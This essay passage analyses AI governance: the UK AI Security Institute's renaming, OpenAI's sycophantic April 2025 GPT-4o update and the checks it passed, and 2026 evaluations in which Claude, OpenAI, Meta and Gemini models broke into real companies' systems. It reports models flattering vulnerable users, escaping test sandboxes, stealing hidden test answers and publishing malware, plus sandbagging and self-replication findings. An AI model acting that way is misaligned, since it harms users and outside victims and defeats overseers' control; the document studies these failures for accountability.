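The critics had quite different concerns. On the day of the announcement, the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, argued in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that the new remit covered only harms with "a clear perpetrator", such as cyberattacks and fraud. It compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. It said that a model could fail in a water system, an electricity grid or a financial market without anyone attacking it, and that models had already shown deception and resistance to being shut down.

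This was a reasonable reading of the press release, because nearly every example in it involved a criminal or an attacker. The group treated the institute's decision to drop its focus on bias as open to debate, and was much less troubled by it. It said American policymakers could copy the new name as long as their institute kept working on technical faults as well as misuse.

Kyle partly answered the center in his statement to Parliament. He cited a warning in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* that risks might come "from the models themselves", and said the institute would be critical to dealing with them. It is unclear whether he had intended this all along or added it after the criticism.

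The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies how AI affects society, objected to the exclusion that the Center for AI Policy could accept. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the government might leave unaddressed a range of harms it had promised to tackle through the AI Safety Institute. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI, which should concern a government that wants people to adopt it. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact feared that decisions about the data used to train models would pass to the largest internet platforms.

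Birtwistle also said it was unclear whether there was still a plan for these harms. Kyle's letter included a plan to fund remedies, but that is different from examining each new model for faults.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US research group, doubted whether the security work itself would be good enough. She took the new partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was considering advanced AI for military use. Such models have their own security weaknesses, and an adversary can extract sensitive data from them. She welcomed the prospect of the UK institute examining these risks, but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear systems before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be insulated from industry partnerships.

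She had some grounds for concern, because the press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. A separate government unit had arranged that deal, but the institute was testing Anthropic's models. The institute has since announced its own partnerships with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the voice company ElevenLabs.

These ties have not stopped the institute from publishing awkward results. In February 2026 it described an automated attack that could break the best-defended AI systems. But it still depends on the companies' goodwill. Ilott and Leung wrote in 2024 that a planned law would give the institute more power and independence, but in September 2025 its staff still described their work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

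### How safety and security researchers judge the same fault

Researchers were already arguing about the terms "safety" and "security" before Kyle renamed the institute. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trace the disagreement to two professional traditions. Safety specialists mostly plan for accidents that harm the world around a system, while security specialists plan for attackers who study the system's defences and adapt.

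The two groups therefore try to reduce different quantities. Suppose L(x) is the harm a model does when it receives the input x. A safety specialist usually tries to reduce the average of L(x) over the inputs people are likely to type, while a security specialist tries to reduce the largest value of L(x) over every input an attacker could choose.

For example, a model might behave properly on all but one of a million inputs. If each bad answer counts as one unit of harm, the average harm is 0.000001 and the maximum is 1. An ordinary user will almost never hit the fault, but an attacker who knows the right input can trigger it every time. A second model that fails on 1,000 of the million inputs has a thousand times the average harm but the same maximum, so a security test that stops at the first successful attack would rate the two models the same. Qi and colleagues warn that a team devoted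 to strong defences may neglect cheap measures that would prevent many accidents but that a determined attacker could get around.

Jailbreaks show how far the judgements can differ. A user might trick a chatbot into giving naive and impractical instructions for building a bomb. Someone judging the answer by the damage it could do would call it inappropriate but not very dangerous, and some critics have dismissed jailbreak research for that reason. A security specialist would still call it a failure, because someone got through a barrier the developer had built. Qi and colleagues add that the same weakness will matter more in a model with more knowledge. Their argument has become stronger as models have improved.

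*AI Safety vs. AI Security* distinguishes safety from security by intent and illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. If noise changes the message, the checksum no longer matches and the receiver notices. But someone who alters the message deliberately can calculate a new checksum, so protecting against them requires a code that depends on a secret key. A team that had only dealt with noise might think its checksum was enough. The paper also gives the reverse case, a medical AI system that is well protected against data theft but unsafe because it is biased.

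Qi and colleagues offer some evidence that organizing work under an official label can leave some risks uncovered. A US research programme on safe learning systems expressly excluded work on defending them against adversaries. American rules already required makers of medical devices to manage risks, but the regulator had to issue separate guidance in 2014 to make sure that they considered cybersecurity, and Congress legislated on it in 2022. Qi and colleagues also found that a 2023 technical report on one of Meta's language models used the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of AI security. In all three examples the official word was "safety" and people left out attackers, so the institute's old name did not guarantee a complete remit either.

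Under both papers' definitions, a model that deceives its operators without prompting from an attacker is a safety problem, but Kyle kept this kind of deception within the Security Institute's remit. He seems to have used "security" for any risk serious enough to concern the police or the armed forces. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios (*Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*) that sorting problems rigidly into bias and content could get out of control very quickly.

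An institute's remit also affects the form of its tests. For its work on crime, the institute wrote requests such as one for help in hiding embezzlement from auditors, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* of May 2025. It put them to several models, and another model graded each answer as substantial, insubstantial or a refusal. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect result. In the career-advice experiment, the request was innocent and the model was supposed to answer it. The fault appeared only when staff compared the answers that different teenagers received, so a model could refuse every criminal request and still steer poorer children away from diplomacy.

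### What the institute published before and after

If the new name changed the institute's work, its publications should show the difference. The AI Security Institute lists 25 blog posts from February 2024 until the renaming and 72 from then until late October 2026. No title in either period mentions bias. The career-advice experiment appeared in a general post about testing methods, so it doesn't show up in a count of titles.

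No title mentioned "cyber" before the renaming, and ten have since. All ten date from 2026, at least a year later, and by then the institute was finding that the length of hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months. Models' improved hacking ability explains the timing more easily than the new name does, although a new team may also need a year to produce results.

The table compares the main topics in the earlier remit and publications with those since February 2025.

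| Topic | Before the renaming | After the renaming | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | In the 2023 remit; tests of career advice and image generators | Absent from the 2025 agenda's list of risks | Dropped |
| Emotional and psychological effects | Part of "societal impacts"; survey on human-like AI | Part of "Human Influence"; work on emotional support and sycophancy | Relabelled and expanded |
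| Persuasion and political information | Under both misuse and societal impacts | Large experiments on persuasion and voters | Relabelled and expanded |
| Loss of control | In the 2023 remit; tests of autonomous behaviour | Separate teams for control and alignment | Expanded |
| Crime | Mainly cybercrime | Own team, covering fraud and child abuse images | Expanded |

The AI Security Institute's work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, grew considerably. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects of a £27 million funding programme, to which other organizations also contributed. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers models that might evade human control. Models' success rate on tests of the skills needed to copy themselves rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Some models could also deliberately underperform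 when told to, though the institute had no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to copy themselves or underperform. These risks don't require a human perpetrator, so the Center for AI Policy's main fear has not come true. The institute has given less coverage to the center's example of a failing water system. Its 2025 agenda mentions risks to critical infrastructure, but none of its blog titles since then mention water, power or finance.

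Work on emotional reliance continued under another heading, "Human Influence". After OpenAI gave ChatGPT a much more natural voice in 2024, the institute responded with a survey, described in *Should AI systems behave like people?*. Most of the British respondents thought that AI should say it is not human and should not express emotions. That heading now includes the post and a June 2026 test of whether AI systems say they are AI when users ask. Such a test would be directly relevant to a chatbot like Meta's "Big sis Billie".

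The May 2025 agenda also promised research on one-sided emotional bonds with AI. The BBC article *One in three using AI for emotional support and conversation, UK says* (Vallance, 2025) describes the institute's later survey of more than 2,000 UK adults. One in three used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and one in 25 did so every day. These figures don't measure how many people came to harm, but the survey shows that a security institute was studying a problem that has no attacker.

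The institute could easily keep studying persuasion because its founding paper had listed it both as a tool for malicious people and as an effect on society. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues, from the institute and the University of Oxford, published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. In their study, AI systems persuaded people better than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A foreign propagandist could use that ability, and so could a company trying to keep its subscribers. The institute's blog does not list this study, so the blog is an incomplete record of the institute's research.

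Bias is the only major topic that clearly disappeared. The closest topic in the 2025 agenda is a plan to study whether some groups are easier for AI to deceive. The agenda still includes career advice, but the question is now whether advice from AI improves or harms users' well-being. A study of this could find that the advice does no harm on average without comparing what the model recommends to richer and poorer teenagers.

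The move away from bias had probably begun before Kyle spoke. In February 2024 the institute said it would build on the career-advice experiment by focusing on psychological effects and effects on people's beliefs. Until the renaming, a researcher could still have proposed another bias test as part of the official remit, but afterwards the proposal would have gone against a minister's public instruction.

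The institute's publications show only part of its work. The institute says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and aims, and a list of posts does not show how many people worked on each topic. It may have run bias tests that it did not publish, but security would be an unlikely reason to keep them secret.

### Why emotional reliance stayed and bias went

The institute dropped bias from its work but kept emotional reliance, although both came under "societal impacts" in 2023 and neither needs a criminal or a hostile state. The word "security" doesn't explain the difference, because if it had led the institute to overlook harms without attackers, both topics should have been dropped. A lack of measurement doesn't explain it either, since the institute had a working test for bias with a very clear result, while harm from emotional reliance is much harder to measure.

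Politics may better explain why Kyle dropped bias. He excluded bias and freedom of speech in the same sentence, and Lutnick complained of censorship when he renamed the American institute. Sestito feared that people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue, as had happened with social media. The British institute was also renamed in the same week that Britain and the United States refused to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris, though the British government said it refused because the text lacked practical clarity and avoided harder questions about national security. Kyle told Onwurah that the change met "public expectations". None of this proves that he dropped bias because it had become partisan, and his own explanation, that other programmes were already dealing with it, is also plausible.

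The institute's existing staff may also have mattered. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, led the work on societal impacts in 2024 with a team that included behavioural scientists, and he is still a research director. A security department that had never employed such people would probably have been slower to study loneliness or flattery. But their presence did not protect the work on bias after a minister ruled it out.

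The institute's own staff had measured bias, so the government knew about the harm when it gave responsibility for it to others. This would be sound if those others could test new models before release, but Kyle never said they could.

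## OpenAI's sycophantic model update of April 2025

OpenAI also had staff studying a harm that its main checks left out. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two post-mortems. In the second, it was unusually frank about the checks that failed.

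### What changed in training

OpenAI's first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April and blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained the mechanism. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. The signals reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Each signal's weight shapes how the finished model behaves.

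The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people can also favour answers that agree with them. Other changes involved the chatbot's memory of its users and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

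Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job and open a café. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each shifted 20% of the weight towards pleasing users would both look harmless in separate tests, but together they would teach the model to flatter.

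### The checks before release

For their *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. They report that engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then compared these in A/B tests, which gave different versions to different subsets of its users. The clear winner was a version that staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it every day.

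The table combines this account with the second post-mortem.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | Mostly malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates | Could block a release |
| Hallucination and deception tests | False or misleading answers | Not published | Mostly tracked progress |
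| Tests of ability and behaviour | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good | Evidence of usefulness |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences, usage | Users liked it | Main reason for release |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | "Slightly off" | Advice, which managers overruled |

OpenAI also checked for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, but only in models that might be at the frontier of AI. It used red teams only for those models and for risky new kinds of product. A personality update to an existing model may therefore have had neither kind of testing.

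OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, including emotional reliance, but the company says this work was not yet part of the release process. The lack of a sycophancy test is hard to excuse on technical grounds, because Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

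The two accounts differ on what the expert testers warned about. According to OpenAI, sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, warned more specifically that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

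Both accounts could be accurate if the testers discussed sycophancy among themselves but reported only an odd tone to the people who approved the release. The warning would then have weakened on its way up, as the engineers' concerns about the O-rings did at NASA. But if the managers had read the Slack channel, they knew what the problem was and released the model anyway. The messages and their dates would show which happened, but neither account includes them.

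OpenAI describes the final decision as a choice between good test results and the "subjective flags" of its testers. It chose the test results, and later called this "the wrong call".

### Four days in April, and the version that came back

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users complained immediately. When one asked mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

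The restored version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI called it "more balanced" in its first post-mortem, which it probably was compared with HH. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August.

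OpenAI therefore missed, or at least underestimated, the sycophancy in HH, but it knew about the milder sycophancy in GG and accepted it. GG may well have mattered more, because hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT and GG was available for much longer. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died.

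The best-known of these deaths is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, according to Edelson PC (2026), his parents' law firm. HH reached the public two weeks later, so it did not cause his death. Better tests of it would not have helped him, but if OpenAI had introduced a sycophancy test a few months earlier, that might have led to a different model.

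### Who received users' warnings

In March, a month before the update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the messages to a few senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this put the new behaviour "on our radar". The warnings went directly to the company's leaders, so departmental barriers can't explain why they were lost.

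The company's investigations team could have checked how common such conversations were, but it was looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and, as the law required, child exploitation material. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say it was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. All of the team's targets involved people misusing the chatbot, and a man who believes that ChatGPT has revealed a secret of physics to him has broken no rule. OpenAI may have had a good reason not to look for distress, since searching private conversations for signs of mental illness is much more intrusive than searching for fraud, although neither account mentions this concern.

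Some users say they warned the company and got no answer. According to Tech Observer, Paul Hebert, who founded a group for people recovering from dependence on AI, alleges in a May 2026 lawsuit that OpenAI did not respond to four suicide notifications sent in 2025. No court has tested the claim. OpenAI's bug bounty covered only security flaws at the time, so it would have been of little use to him.

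Some OpenAI staff knew about the risk long before 2025. In 2020 the companion app Replika ran on an OpenAI language model, and users were writing online that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, an OpenAI policy researcher, asked the model about eating disorders and suicide and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues shared her concern, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content". The ban dealt with sexual material, but Krueger had been worried about vulnerable people relying on the model. She told the newspaper that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

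In autumn 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied emotional attachment to ChatGPT. They analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may simply use a chatbot more. Even so, it gave the safety researchers some reason to distrust frequent use as a sign of success, while the product team counted more frequent returns in a version's favour in its A/B tests.

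### How many users show signs of distress

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what percentage of users showed signs of serious problems in a given week. The last column applies these percentages to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at about that time.

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
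|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

To get these figures, staff wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, which outside clinicians reviewed, and used them to find matching conversations in real traffic. One person can appear in more than one row, so the rows cannot be added to get the total number of people.

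OpenAI warns that small differences in method can greatly change such low rates. Suppose 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users would flag 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly. The apparent rate would be 0.16%, more than twice the true rate of 0.07%. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough real cases, but it does not give the detector's error rates or say whether the published percentages allow for them. The detector could also miss people who hide their distress.

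We can't tell from the figures how many people ChatGPT harmed, because some of its users would have had psychosis or suicidal thoughts anyway. We also can't learn much about the April update from them, since staff drew the sample after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI could learn more by applying the same definitions to conversations from the weeks before, during and after the release of HH, if it still has them. A rise in late April and a fall after the withdrawal would be fairly strong evidence that the update had affected people's state of mind, or at least what they told the chatbot.

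### The tests OpenAI has added

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give its testers' impressions more weight and to let some volunteers try certain models early. In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that more than 170 mental health experts helped with the work.

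OpenAI reported large improvements between the August and October versions of GPT-5. In difficult conversations, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis, mania and similar problems, from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance, and from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm. Suicide had the highest starting score and was the only one of the three subjects that OpenAI had long included in its safety tests. This fits the idea that a company improves what it tests, though the three sets of questions may not be equally hard.

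Part of the improvement probably comes from the choice of questions. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the old model was bound to score poorly. The automated grading also applies the company's own definition of a good answer. In a more independent check, clinicians judged that the October model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. They agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases, so there is no exact standard for a good answer.

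The new tests make it much less likely that OpenAI would release a model like HH without measuring its effect on vulnerable users. But the October announcement does not specify what score would stop a release. Gradual dependence also remains hard to test for. Dr Nina Vasan of Stanford University, whose laboratory tested GPT-5 with Common Sense Media, praised the model's specific advice but said it could not detect harmful patterns over longer conversations. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations, and reported more than 95% reliability on a set of difficult ones.

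OpenAI later described using "safety summaries" to recognize risks that become clear only over time. The company applies the method to self-harm and harm to others and said it might extend it to biology or cybersecurity, but did not mention emotional reliance.

### The lawsuits

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits over ChatGPT. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) says the plaintiffs allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 a judge let that case continue alongside the state proceedings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

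State governments then sued OpenAI, Florida in June and eight more states on 14 October. The eight suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that it manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later the same month, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

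OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It added that no system can be perfect and that rules should cover the whole industry. Seven of the eight attorneys general were Republicans, but an earlier investigation had support from both parties. In June, 42 attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on subjects including sycophancy, child safety and user retention, as Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported.

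As with Character.AI, the legal action came after the harm and had to rely on existing law. No law mentioned sycophancy in April 2025, so the states have applied consumer protection law to it.

### Why did the update get through?

One well-supported explanation is that OpenAI set up its safety teams to prevent catastrophes and misuse, so they were not looking for a model that was too agreeable. The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and the investigations team searched for wrongdoing. OpenAI also said that advice on deeply personal matters "wasn't a primary focus" at the time. However, the tests did cover questions about suicide, and safety researchers had studied emotional attachment the previous autumn. People at OpenAI were looking for harms of this kind, but their work was not part of the process for approving a new model. This is closer to a silo than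 anything at Meta, where the child-safety staff took their objections to the people who made the decision. It may also have been an ordinary delay, since a sycophancy test was already under way when OpenAI released HH.

The safety teams' priorities help explain why OpenAI had no sycophancy test, but they are a weaker explanation for why it released the update after the Model Behavior team had objected. OpenAI's explanation is that the testers had only impressions, while everyone else had numbers. That seems right but incomplete. OpenAI measured hallucinations and deception but mostly used the results to track progress, so it might have released HH even if it had finished a sycophancy test in March and HH had scored badly. The testers needed the authority to stop a release, which Meta's child-safety staff also lacked. OpenAI's promise to block releases on qualitative evidence would address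 this. The best sign that it has kept the promise would be a release it delayed solely because of its testers' doubts.

The states suing OpenAI prefer a simpler explanation, that the company wanted people to use ChatGPT more. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team, and HH did well on it. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" because of competition and told staff that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a target of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

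But the October memo shows what the company wanted six months after the update, when its competitors had probably become stronger. In April OpenAI withdrew HH within days, even though its trial users had come back more often. In August it released a less validating model, which some users found cold. A company that cared only about growth would probably have done neither, unless it feared losing more users through bad publicity than it gained through flattery. OpenAI says that it wants "healthy engagement" and that people return because ChatGPT is useful. Its managers could have believed this and still made the same mistake, by taking users' enjoyment of flattery as proof of a better product.

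It is difficult to tell how much growth targets, rather than a preference for numerical evidence, drove the decision to release the update, because usage figures were among the numbers that outweighed the testers' doubts. If managers misread the A/B tests, requiring models to pass a sycophancy test before release should mostly solve the problem. If they understood the tests and wanted the extra use, they would be under pressure to set the passing score low. The records that the 42 attorneys general demanded could show whether managers misread the tests, particularly any message from the week of the release that mentions both the testers' objections and the number of returning users.

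## AI models that broke into real systems during 2026 security tests

At OpenAI, testers and managers disagreed about a model before its release. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies had to explain what their models had already done. Specialists agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what kind of failure had occurred.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which versions of Claude, the company's AI model, broke into outside organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. In each test, the model had to attack a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the settings had left the test environment, built by an outside supplier, connected to the internet. The models also ran without the safeguards that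 block hacking in Anthropic's released products, which would have defeated the purpose of the test.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional company in its test. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system but stopped when it concluded that the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library from which programmers download code. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked a login, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so people had plenty of time to notice.

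### Who found the break-ins, and when

PyPI's security system removed the package within an hour, as it would any other malware, but this did not alert Anthropic. The company started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a more sophisticated break-in on 21 July. Two of OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They did this to steal the hidden answers to their own test, according to The Next Web.

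Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began a review on 23 July, stopped all hacking tests that day and had found three incidents by 24 July. On 27 July they told the victims and Irregular, the company that had supplied the test environment. The earliest break-ins dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed them either.

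The fourth incident happened in January, but staff did not find it until August. The company's July review had missed it because the AI agent searching for relevant transcripts overlooked some. Staff found it while assembling transcripts for an investigation by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

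Before July, hardly anyone was looking for this kind of harm. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the security drive missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Staff generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had finished. Evaluations may have been overlooked partly because a test environment full of fictional companies contains nothing worth stealing, so it looked low-risk under the usual security threat model, even though the danger was to people outside the environment.

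### One set of events, four diagnoses

The table compares how four professions would read the Anthropic incidents.

| Profession | Diagnosis | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | An environment that should have been sealed was open | Network settings and activity logs | Stronger isolation, live monitoring |
| Alignment | Models discounted signs that their surroundings were real | The models' written reasoning, replays of the incidents | Better training, new tests before release |
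| Law | Models entered other companies' systems without permission | Harm to each victim, the wording of laws and exemptions | Notice to victims, investigations, possible fines |
| Operations | A company and its supplier misunderstood each other | Test instructions, agreements, checks before each run | Rules for suppliers, explicit limits for each test |

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos had called the Hugging Face breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story". A day after Anthropic's first report, McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* described what Anthropic had reported as another version of the same problem, with the same lessons. The security experts in Simmons (2026), *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, also thought the main lesson was about operational controls. Both views are well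 supported, since none of the four incidents could have happened in a sealed environment.

Operations staff most need to know why two companies had different ideas about whether the environment was sealed. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and said neither company had known about the open connection. Anthropic's instructions also did not tell the models which systems they could attack. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state the limits of every exercise, check the network settings beforehand and confirm that the task is possible, because a model that cannot reach its intended target may look for another.

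A lawyer would start with the victims, who had not agreed to take part in a test. It is much less clear whom the law should hold responsible. US computer-crime law, for example, generally requires intentional access, and nobody at Anthropic meant the models to attack a real company. AI incident-reporting laws may not help much either, since California's would probably not have covered these break-ins.

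Which incident looks worst depends on whether incidents are judged by their impact or by the model's behavior. In July, Anthropic considered Opus 4.7's attacks the most serious in impact, because the model had reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In September, it was most concerned about Mythos 5, because of how that model had behaved. A security or legal department that ranked incidents by damage might have spent most of its time on Opus 4.7.

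### Why Anthropic changed its mind

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). It reasoned that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that biased reasoning and recklessness, two forms of misalignment, were also involved. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. Recklessness is a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

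The new diagnosis came from experiments and a closer reading of the transcripts. Researchers showed the outputs that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to have come from real systems, so the model could recognize the evidence. During the incident, however, it had clearly treated new evidence as real in its written reasoning only three times, or for about 1% of its actions.

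Next, the researchers replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. If a false belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it. Just before the model committed to publishing the package, they added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which its reasoning acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the signs. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told explicitly that it was dealing with a live system on the public internet. Even then, it searched for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

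Reminding the model of the exercise's limits had a similarly fragile effect. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in the original incident, so a single warning at the start might not have been enough.

These experiments have weaknesses. Language models graded many of the results, and a model may behave differently in an edited transcript than it did in the original test. Attempts to read the model's internal state gave only weak evidence that its stated beliefs were inaccurate. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, although it has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation initially lasting eight weeks.

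Anthropic published the July report as a company announcement and the September one as alignment research, so different departments may have produced the two diagnoses. But the July report doesn't name the team that did the review, and it already contained much of the awkward evidence, including a quote from Mythos 5's reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". Whoever wrote it had noticed the behaviour but gave it less weight than the September report did.

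Haste is part of the explanation, since Anthropic published its July report within a week of finding the incidents. Self-interest may be another part, because a misconfigured test is less embarrassing for an AI company than a misaligned model, and the July report compared Anthropic's incidents favourably with OpenAI's. The September report is harder to explain by self-interest, because it withdrew the more flattering diagnosis. Alignment researchers also had methods, such as replaying edited transcripts, that a network engineer would have had little reason to use.

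### Meta, Google and OpenAI

Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another organization during a test. Meta said the model had exploited a weakness in an outside service much as other companies' models had, according to Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* quotes a statement that blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the supplier that Anthropic had used. This is an operations explanation of the breach.

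Google's model Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also in tests by Irregular. Google learned of this at the end of July and decided it did not need to tell the public, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026). Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said the company had made sure that the three victims knew.

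Google did not consider the behaviour misaligned, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google argued that Gemini had mistaken the companies for authorized targets and had stopped when it determined that they were real. Google may be right, and Gemini may simply have behaved better than Mythos 5, but stopping once is weak evidence of that. Anthropic's internal research model also stopped, but when researchers replayed its run from earlier points, it usually continued the attack. Google would need similar experiments to rule out misalignment with much confidence.

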